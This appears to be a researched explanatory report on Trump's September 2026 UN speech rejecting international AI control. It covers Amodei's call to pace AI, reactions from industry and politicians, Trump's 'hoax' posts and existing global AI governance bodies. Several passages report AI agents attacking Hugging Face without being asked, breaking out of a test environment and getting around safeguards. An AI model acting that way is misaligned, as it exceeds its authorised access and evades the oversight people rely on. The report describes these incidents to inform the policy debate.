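# Trump's September 2026 speech to the United Nations on AI: what he rejected, why, and how others answered

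## What led up to the speech?

On 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected international control of artificial intelligence in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Ten days earlier, the head of one of the leading American AI companies had asked the whole industry to slow down. Americans were due to elect a new Congress six weeks after the speech, and AI had become an election issue.

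### What a speech to the General Assembly can change

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, each with one vote. Its yearly session opens in September with the general debate, about a week of speeches by heads of state and government or their ministers. They can speak on any subject, and nobody votes on what they say.

A president's speech to the General Assembly has little legal effect. It cannot amend an American statute, which takes an act of Congress, or bring the United States into a treaty, which takes the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. In narrow circumstances, a public promise can bind a country under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, including one its foreign minister made to the General Assembly. But a government that refuses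 to take part in something has promised nothing, so Trump could have reversed himself the next morning without breaking any obligation. Such a speech still has practical effects, because American diplomats follow the position it sets out and other governments learn from it what Washington is unlikely to sign.

The General Assembly has little power to compel states. Its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, which a state may ignore even after voting for them. The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but a substantive decision needs nine votes from its 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Because the United States can veto Council decisions and decline to join treaties, the UN has no procedure for imposing AI rules on it against its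 government's will.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent can search files, write and run programs, and connect to other machines. Alignment is the work of trying to make such systems pursue what people actually want.

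Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An agent with a badly chosen goal and enough skill at copying itself to other computers would be enough to cause this, even without malice. "Pacing", the central term in the September argument, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety measures can keep up.

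### Amodei's essay

People in the AI industry had publicly expressed unease before September's best-known document appeared. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), a blog post of 6 September, quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Over the next week, employees of OpenAI's rival Anthropic warned that AI on its present course could lead to human extinction. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) describes one of them as a whistleblower, who said that AI could "kill us all" by 2030.

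On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He had already called AI an existential risk in January, but thought then that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*).

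Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm just as badly aligned and much more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timeframe is his own judgement of where capabilities were heading.

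He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting model training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

Amodei calls the step that Anthropic took immediately "embedded evaluators". Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing employee-level access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how models are trained as well as the finished products. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The case for the step is that outsiders now mostly know only what the companies decide to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*,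 highlights his admission about Anthropic's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Under "democratic coordination", frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

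Under "global coordination", the United States and other democracies would try to reach whatever understanding they can with authoritarian governments, and would take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies. This part of Amodei's plan comes closest to what Trump rejected ten days later. It is also the most tentative, and Amodei warns that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

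The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up, and Amodei includes this in his own argument. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. If they slow by more, he says, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious security risk. How far they can slow down therefore depends on how long that lead is and on whether Beijing would agree to slow down too.

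He also had to explain why he now wanted a delay he had thought pointless in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though that depends on how much safety research can get done in that time.

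### Who agreed and who did not

The endorsements came the same day, according to Berkowitz. The essay went up at 10 a.m. New York time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

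A social media post is not a binding commitment, and the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. But Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a stock market listing has a greater financial cost than posting. Puel describes Anthropic's commitment as modest, but the first that any AI laboratory had made without waiting for the others.

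David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, was not persuaded, and late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep competitors out. His challenge had some force because, although Anthropic had committed itself to inspection, the limits on speed in Amodei's plan depended on other companies and on governments. Two days after the essay, Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax on Truth Social, his social network.

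The most prominent opponent inside the industry was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier companies depend on. He called the fears overblown (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). On 15 September he, Amodei and Altman all appeared at a business conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026, citing the *Guardian*).

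*三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the conference from 虎嗅网, sets out the argument behind the slogan. Huang regards safety as a matter of engineering quality. He thinks a company that does not trust its system should repair it and delay the release, but that this is no reason for everyone else to slow down. He also sees no need for new laws or regulators, since the market and existing product liability law already punish defective products.

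This works reasonably well for a product that harms the customer who bought it, but less well for the incident that had alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Delaying a release does not prevent an accident during testing, and the victim was another company, not a customer. As 虎嗅网 points out, Huang also had a commercial interest in speed, because laboratories that slow down need fewer chips. Sacks had accused the other side of self-interest too, so motives do little to show who is right.

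The supporters of pacing did not fully agree with one another. Altman told the conference that it was dangerous for a company to say it would slow down only if its rivals did, because each company is responsible for safety whatever the others do. That position is hard to reconcile with a plan that leaves limits on speed to joint agreement. Amodei argued that slowing down need not ruin the business, because companies had so far taken up only 5 to 10 per cent of the value that existing models could give them. He therefore saw no need to tie commercial returns to the pace of the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for weeks, and had begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry.

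According to Martindale, Western companies at the frontier favoured a slowdown, while advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much less keen on one. He also counts the Chinese authorities among those who dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, as Trump and Huang did.

### Hinton's warning to the senators

Geoffrey Hinton joined the call for a slowdown within two days of the essay. He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he considered the risk of losing control significant and said experts were guessing at the odds.

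On 16 September Hinton went to the Capitol to speak at a private briefing. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had invited senators of both parties, as Stan (2026) announced beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The other speakers on the programme were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The public knows Hinton's message largely from his remarks to reporters. Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, citing the American broadcaster NBC, reports that he said perhaps only a year remained to put safeguards in place before people lost control completely.

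Hinton based his reasoning on his colleagues' shortening forecasts. Researchers used to expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, in 30 to 50 years. Then they said 10 or 20, and now many said a few years or less. He added that AI had begun to design better AI, and that "we need to slow down". Given his own remark about guessing, the year is best read by legislators as a sign of how urgent he thought the matter was, not as a measured deadline.

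### An election issue

The midterm elections on 3 November would fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI entered the campaign in two largely unrelated ways.

AI companies were building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run their models, across the United States. These need land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, and when a utility builds power plants and lines to serve them, households may end up paying part of the cost. Voters of both parties were increasingly alarmed about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). An international agreement on AI safety would not have lowered anyone's electricity bill, but because of this grievance, a politician who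 spoke against the AI companies already had an audience.

The other route was fear of the technology itself, which also drew people from both parties. CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater* (2026) reports that Sanders, who wanted a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, appeared at the same AI safety rally as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that they might introduce within days, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. In the House, members were pleading with the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session so that it could act. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, reported that experts worried the chance to regulate was closing fast as the elections approached.

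Shortly before the general debate, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call.

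## What did Trump say about AI, and did he call the fears a hoax?

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not accept any global control of AI, that the technology had a new name, and that the people who feared it had been wrong before. He had called their fears a hoax on Truth Social eight days earlier, but he did not directly do so in the speech.

### The passage and its transcripts

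The speech lasted almost 38 minutes. Roll Call, a Washington news outlet that transcribes Trump's public remarks, counts 5,230 words. Trump reached AI about half an hour in, after attacking immigration, and gave it roughly 450 words, less than a tenth of the total. Almost a third of those words were about the new name.

Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length and links to the recording. In *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, Stan (2026) could not find an official White House transcript on the day of the speech and noticed that news outlets' versions differed in places.

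Most of the differences between the published quotations are trivial. Slashdot has "hereinafter", a legal word for "from here on", while the Associated Press story *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) has "here and after". Trump seems to have said "control for the artificial intelligence", but AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) leaves out the "for".

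The words "we have to be careful" are harder to interpret. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, ends the quotation there, so it reads as a warning that AI is amazing but people must be careful with it. In Slashdot's version, Trump continues with "in fact, it is exactly the opposite of what it purports", evidently still talking about the word "artificial", so he may have meant only that people should be careful what they call it. Either way, he promised caution later in the passage, when he turned to law enforcement and said "we will be very careful", plainly referring to the technology.

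### The "globalist scheme"

Trump opened by saying that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. On the American right, "globalist" is a hostile word for people who would hand national decisions to international bodies. Trump used it elsewhere in the speech when he told the UN to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", according to *Trump at UN* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times. He also attacked efforts to create global taxes and urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court, so international control of AI was one of several things he presented as overreach.

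Trump did not say whose scheme it was, and he named no treaty, agency or government in that passage. Borenstein reports that less than an hour earlier, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for the "responsible pacing of AI" from the same podium. Trump may have been answering him.

How much Trump ruled out depends on what counts as control. An international body with the power to license or forbid AI models clearly would count, but a promise between the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous accidents probably would not, because neither country would control the other. "Any attempt" is broad, but it refers to attempts at control, and Trump did not say he would refuse to talk to other governments about AI.

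Trump also did not say in that sentence what he would accept at home. Stan cites the technology writer Lance Ulanoff, who thought the real message was that Trump wanted no regulation of AI in the United States or abroad. Trump was explicit about regulation abroad, but the better evidence for his position at home is his 14 September post, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

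### From "artificial" to "super"

The renaming began with a poll on Truth Social a few days before the speech, Kovac reports. Trump wrote that many people thought the existing words were inaccurate and "very ineloquent". He asked his followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, but the name he announced in New York was none of these.

His reason was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake". The word can mean fake, as in an artificial smile, but it can also mean made by people instead of by nature, as in artificial light. The computer scientists who coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, meant it in the second sense.

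Trump said that from now on all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use "super", which he called the "much more accurate term". He offered the abbreviation SI. He was less sure of success here than anywhere else in the passage: "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

AI researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability far above that of humans, which a system might reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term widely known with his 2014 book of that title. But Trump applied it to all AI, which includes spam filters.

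The two terms sound identical, and in print only a space separates them. Reporters confused them within hours. Borenstein's report spells Trump's new name as two words in one quotation and as one word in the next. Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, summarised the speech as a plan to "advance superintelligence". A reader who knows the research term would take that as a pledge to build machines far cleverer than people, but Trump had pledged to encourage AI in general. His closing boast that the United States "leads the world in Super Intelligence" could be misread in the same way, because in the research sense it implies that such machines already exist.

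The overlap could also confuse the debate in Congress, where Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. A proposal to ban superintelligence covers a narrow class of very powerful systems, but to someone who has adopted Trump's vocabulary, it sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots. Trump gave no sign that he chose the name to cause this confusion, and complained only about how the old name sounded.

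The announcement did not by itself change any document. A president can direct federal agencies to use a new term, as Trump had done before. In January 2025 he ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in federal records. That September he authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. Likewise, only Congress can change the term "artificial intelligence" in statutes that define it, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and agencies applying those laws must use that term at least where they rely on the definition. Trump alone could put "super intelligence" into executive orders, press releases and the names of new offices, but he could not change the wording of the statutes behind them.

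The leaders who spoke after Trump that day still said "artificial intelligence", Borenstein reports. Trump himself went back to "AI" about a minute after announcing the change to "SI". He corrected himself in the middle of a slogan, saying "Whoever wins AI" and then adding "and now I say, whoever wins SI".

### Climate, China and growth

After the renaming, Trump conceded that every major new technology "brings challenges" and that this one was no exception. He then said the people worried about those challenges were "the very same people" who had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming, and that they were now saying AI would kill us all and robots would attack.

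Trump is arguing from a track record, and listeners do have some reason to discount a warning from a group that has already raised a false alarm. But the argument requires that the first alarm was false and that the same group raised both, and Trump supported neither point. Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which contained no claim that everyone would die. In this passage, Trump also said nothing about AI itself that would show the warnings to be wrong. He did not mention the Hugging Face attack, one of the two reasons Amodei had given for slowing down.

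Trump then said that "whoever wins" the technology "wins". He did not say what winning would consist of or how anyone would know it had happened. He also said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and everyone else too, but did not say by what measure. Together, the two claims make a case for speed, because if the contest has a single winner and America is ahead, slowing down can only make America more likely to lose.

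He then said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Amodei would probably agree that AI is that important, but he draws the opposite conclusion, because a technology that powerful could also do a great deal of damage if it went wrong.

### The Department of Justice as the check

Trump said law enforcement would back up his promise to be careful. "That's why we have a Department of Justice", he said, adding that his government had already used it powerfully on "this very subject" and got quick results. He did not name the case. He said other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that".

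The Justice Department prosecutes crimes and brings lawsuits, so it usually acts after someone has broken an existing law. A regulator can set requirements in advance, such as requiring a company to test a model before releasing it. Prosecution can deter a company that knows it is about to break the law, but it is less useful against accidents or conduct that no law yet forbids, and loss of control could easily involve both.

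Almost immediately afterward, Trump said of AI, "We're gonna encourage it, not rein it in." This seems to conflict with his promise to rein things in. Most likely, he meant to encourage AI as a whole while prosecuting particular companies or people who misbehave. The two remarks help explain why reports of the same minute of speech differed. The Reuters summary says that law enforcement agencies would rein in the sector if needed. Stan's account opens with the pledge to encourage AI and leaves the Justice Department out of its summary.

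The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann, of the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one side in New York had turned AI into a science-fiction film and the other into "a nonissue". The second description, aimed at Trump, is a little too strong, because he acknowledged challenges and said who would deal with them. He did dismiss the possibility that AI systems themselves, rather than the people using them, might become the danger.

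### Where the word "hoax" came in the speech

Trump said "hoax" twice in the AI passage, once about Russia and once about Ukraine. He compared the warnings about AI with those about climate change, and said the "same group of people" was behind both and had invented the "Russia Russia Russia hoax". After Ukraine, he also listed climate change and open borders, but did not use the word for either.

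"Russia" is his shorthand for the investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election and his campaign's contacts with Russians. "Ukraine" refers to his pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, which led to his first impeachment in 2019. Neither has anything to do with AI. He mentioned them to comment on the character of the people who warn about it.

The Reuters summary says that Trump "repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax", which is a fair interpretation of the speech but not a quotation from it. Trump said that the inventors of two hoaxes were now spreading alarm about AI. A listener would naturally conclude that the alarm was a third hoax, but he did not say so in the speech. The source for quoting him as calling AI fears a hoax is his post of 14 September.

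### The posts of 14 September

In Ireland on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump said that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. On Monday he posted about AI at least five times.

Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) quotes at length a post Trump wrote that morning. His aides had reportedly been urging him to change course and announce some AI rules in a prime-time address. Instead he wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country had. He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that his administration had used it to stop AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, giving Amodei as an example. He also wrote, in another phrase that newspapers picked up, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He said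 only China was happy about it, and ended with a warning to traitors and leakers.

Trump used the word "hoax" in a separate post the same day. "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad," he wrote, "is a HOAX", as quoted in an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He applied "hoax" to the idea that AI is dangerous, and separately alleged a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers", which would include people who object to a data center near their homes. Later accounts often merge the two claims.

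In the same post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had only just promised not to obstruct AI, and that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in America. Stan (2026) tried to trace both claims in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Trump did not say where Xi had made the promise. Google had said a week earlier that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data centre sites, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

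Trump followed with three more posts within 20 minutes, according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In the first, he called AI's critics revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that people would soon learn whom they were working for. In the second, he named himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. He called this "even wilder" than the Russia hoax or "the Global Warming Scam". In the third, he wrote, "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax". He said the people behind it were all "Radical Left Dumocrats" and hoped that "the Voters have seen the light".

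Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, Stan reports. On the same Monday, Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

Much of the UN passage repeated these posts in milder language. The slogan about winning, the lead over China, the attacking robots, the climate comparison, Russia and Ukraine, and the claim that existing powers are enough had all appeared on 14 September. In New York, Trump left out the conspiracy, the traitors, the Democrats and Amodei's name, and did not directly call AI a hoax. He added the "globalist scheme" and the new name. It is not known whether he or a speechwriter softened the language on purpose, but he did not withdraw any of his earlier claims.

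### What he meant by "hoax"

A hoax is ordinarily a deception in which someone makes a claim they know is false. Politicians use the word more loosely, and Trump's posts allow three meanings. He could mean that the danger is invented; that his opponents are exploiting public worry to win votes, whether or not the danger is real; or that someone is spreading fear because they stand to profit from it.

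The choice matters because only the first meaning is a claim about AI. People can exploit a real danger for votes or make money from it, as flood insurers do.

Trump's own sentences fit the first meaning best, because they are about whether something is true. In "AI taking over the World… is a HOAX", the hoax is the takeover, and in his last post of the day it is "the claim that" a takeover will happen. The comparison with global warming also fits this meaning, since Trump has long maintained that global warming is not a real problem.

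Trump does seem to see some danger in AI. At the UN he spoke of challenges and of being careful, and on the morning of the "HOAX" post he boasted that he had stopped AI companies from doing bad things. Those remarks are about companies and people who misuse the technology, so he could believe in that danger and still dismiss the idea of machines escaping human control. But the phrase "and all other things bad" covers every harm AI might do, so it does not fit even that position. It looks more like exaggeration than a considered view.

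The White House later endorsed the second meaning. On 28 September an official told Axios that by "hoax" Trump meant Democrats using concern about AI to score points weeks before the midterms (Lotz, 2026, *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"*). Trump's words offer some support for this reading, since he blamed Democrats and appealed to voters in the same post in which he called the takeover claim a hoax.

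Trump's past use of the word "hoax" supports it too. He has regularly applied it to accusations he considers politically motivated, even where nobody disputes the underlying events. He calls the Ukraine affair a hoax, although his own White House released a record of the telephone call at the centre of it. At a rally in South Carolina in February 2020, he complained that Democrats were politicising the coronavirus and called this "their new hoax". When critics accused him of denying that the virus was real, he replied that he had meant the Democrats' conduct. That explanation was reasonable, because he had just been talking about their conduct.

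The same defence works less well for September 2026. This time Trump said three times what the hoax was, and each time it was a prediction about what AI would do. Only afterwards did he name the Democrats, as the people spreading it. The unnamed official's version still blames the Democrats but leaves out the claim they were supposed to have invented. The official also gave it two weeks after the posts, on the day Pope Leo XIV told reporters that experts' concerns were not "fake news". It is good evidence of how the White House wanted people to understand the president by then, but weak evidence of what he meant when he wrote the posts.

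Trump was also wrong to say of the people raising the alarm that "these are all" radical Democrats. Amodei, the only one he named that day, runs a company. Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, Steve Bannon had appeared at a safety rally, Republican senators were helping to draft a safety bill, and some of Trump's own aides reportedly wanted new rules. Democrats may well have seen an electoral opportunity in the issue, but they were not the only people worried about it.

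There is even less support for the third meaning. Trump accused the critics of disloyalty, saying that they were working for people who do not have America's interests at heart and that China was pleased, but he did not say that anyone was making money. If anything, his question about industry leaders implied that profit was not their motive, since its premise was that the regulation they want would ruin them. The Associated Press took the question as a criticism of their business sense.

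He may have meant the question as a hint that something else was going on. If so, David Sacks had already offered an explanation, regulatory capture. The columnist Timothy Carney answered the question the same day in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026). In a well-known example from the tobacco industry, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while its competitors complained that the law would lock in its lead. This does not quite refute Trump, because he had asked about regulation severe enough to bankrupt the firms that request it, and Philip Morris expected to do well. But it does show that it isn't strange for a company to ask for rules, and that its motive may be commercial.

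Huang made the profit argument most clearly. According to Lotz, he had suggested at a conference that the panic was a way for the cybersecurity industry to find new business. The pope appears to have had this kind of argument in mind when he spoke of people who attributed the warnings to "financial or some other kind of benefit". Trump had not made this argument in the posts or at the UN.

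## Was there a plan for global control of AI?

In September 2026 no international body could license an AI model, inspect the company that built it or order anyone to switch it off. Governments had not agreed on a text to create such a body. Some wanted to move in that direction, and the day before Trump's speech a group of leaders published an appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

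Trump did not say which proposal he meant by "globalist scheme." The phrase could refer to any of half a dozen things, most of which impose no obligations on anyone.

### What the UN had set up

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, two years to the day before Trump spoke. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a long General Assembly resolution on what the UN should work on in the coming decades. One of the Compact's five objectives covers AI. Under it, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on how to govern the technology. Most of the Compact deals with other matters, such as internet access in poor countries and the handling of data.

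The United States, then under President Joe Biden, joined the consensus on the Compact. The Compact is only a recommendation, so it commits Trump to very little. The General Assembly plans to review progress at the session that opens in September 2027.

The Assembly kept both promises on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The panel covers only non-military AI. Its main task is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe what research has found about a danger but may not tell governments which rules to adopt.

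The panel assesses existing research and has no right to demand anything from a company, so it cannot make a laboratory hand over private test results. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would see far more of a company than the UN's experts can.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Secretary-General had drawn up the list of members after an open call for candidates, with no more than two people from any one country. Two of the members are American.

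A majority could therefore appoint the panel's members over Washington's objection, but it could not give the panel authority over an American company. In July the panel presented a preliminary report, which no government had to act on. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) summarises the report as a warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

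Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars.

Under the resolution, the formal product of each meeting of the Dialogue is a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line or vote on it, and it cannot oblige them to do anything. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Dialogue "called for" a global governance system, which sounds more like a decision than a summary.

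The participants agreed on little that a co-chair could have turned into rules. The three scholars compared the written statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. They also found very little about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security. Universal access to AI was the only recurring theme they thought could lead to real commitments, and countries that came to Geneva to ask for more AI are unlikely to be part of a plot to hold it back.

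Semafor notes that the leaders of the American frontier AI labs stayed away from the Geneva meetings. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027.

### A European treaty and a Chinese one

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day, again under Biden.

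A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks in some other suitable way. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the convention would at best cover part of what alarmed Amodei.

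The convention's enforcement is mild. Each state sets up its own oversight, reports to a conference of all the parties, and settles disagreements with other states by negotiation. The convention has no inspectors or fines, and no court of its own.

Even these duties do not apply to the United States, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. Under general treaty law, a country that has signed a treaty should avoid defeating its purpose until the country makes clear that it will not join. This obligation is weak and easy to end. In 2002 George W. Bush's government ended a similar one, under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, by sending the UN a short letter.

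China's project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is newer. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it on 16 July 2026, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. It was therefore more than a proposal when Trump spoke. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

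WAICO is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries. These official accounts mention promoting safe AI, but no power to inspect or punish anyone.

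The United States is not a member of WAICO, so it has no duties under the agreement. WAICO could still affect American companies indirectly. If its members adopted common technical standards, a company that wanted to sell AI in Brazil or Indonesia might have to meet them. This would not amount to world government, though an American president could reasonably dislike it, mainly because China would be leading the effort.

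### The leaders' call of 21 September

The appeal that most resembles Trump's description is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the day before Trump spoke. Stubb's office published the full two-page text.

It had 22 signatories at its launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. The others were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries:

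- Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The usual press description, "mostly European", is therefore only just accurate. Two of the names were Finland's president and prime minister. The appeal stayed open to other leaders, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that it had support from 21 countries by the next day. Kazakhstan had also signed the agreement on China's organisation, so the two camps overlap slightly.

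The signatories first warn that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, evidently a reference to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. They then make three demands, each addressed to a different party.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They do not say who would make the testing mandatory. A national law or a treaty could do so, but they propose neither.

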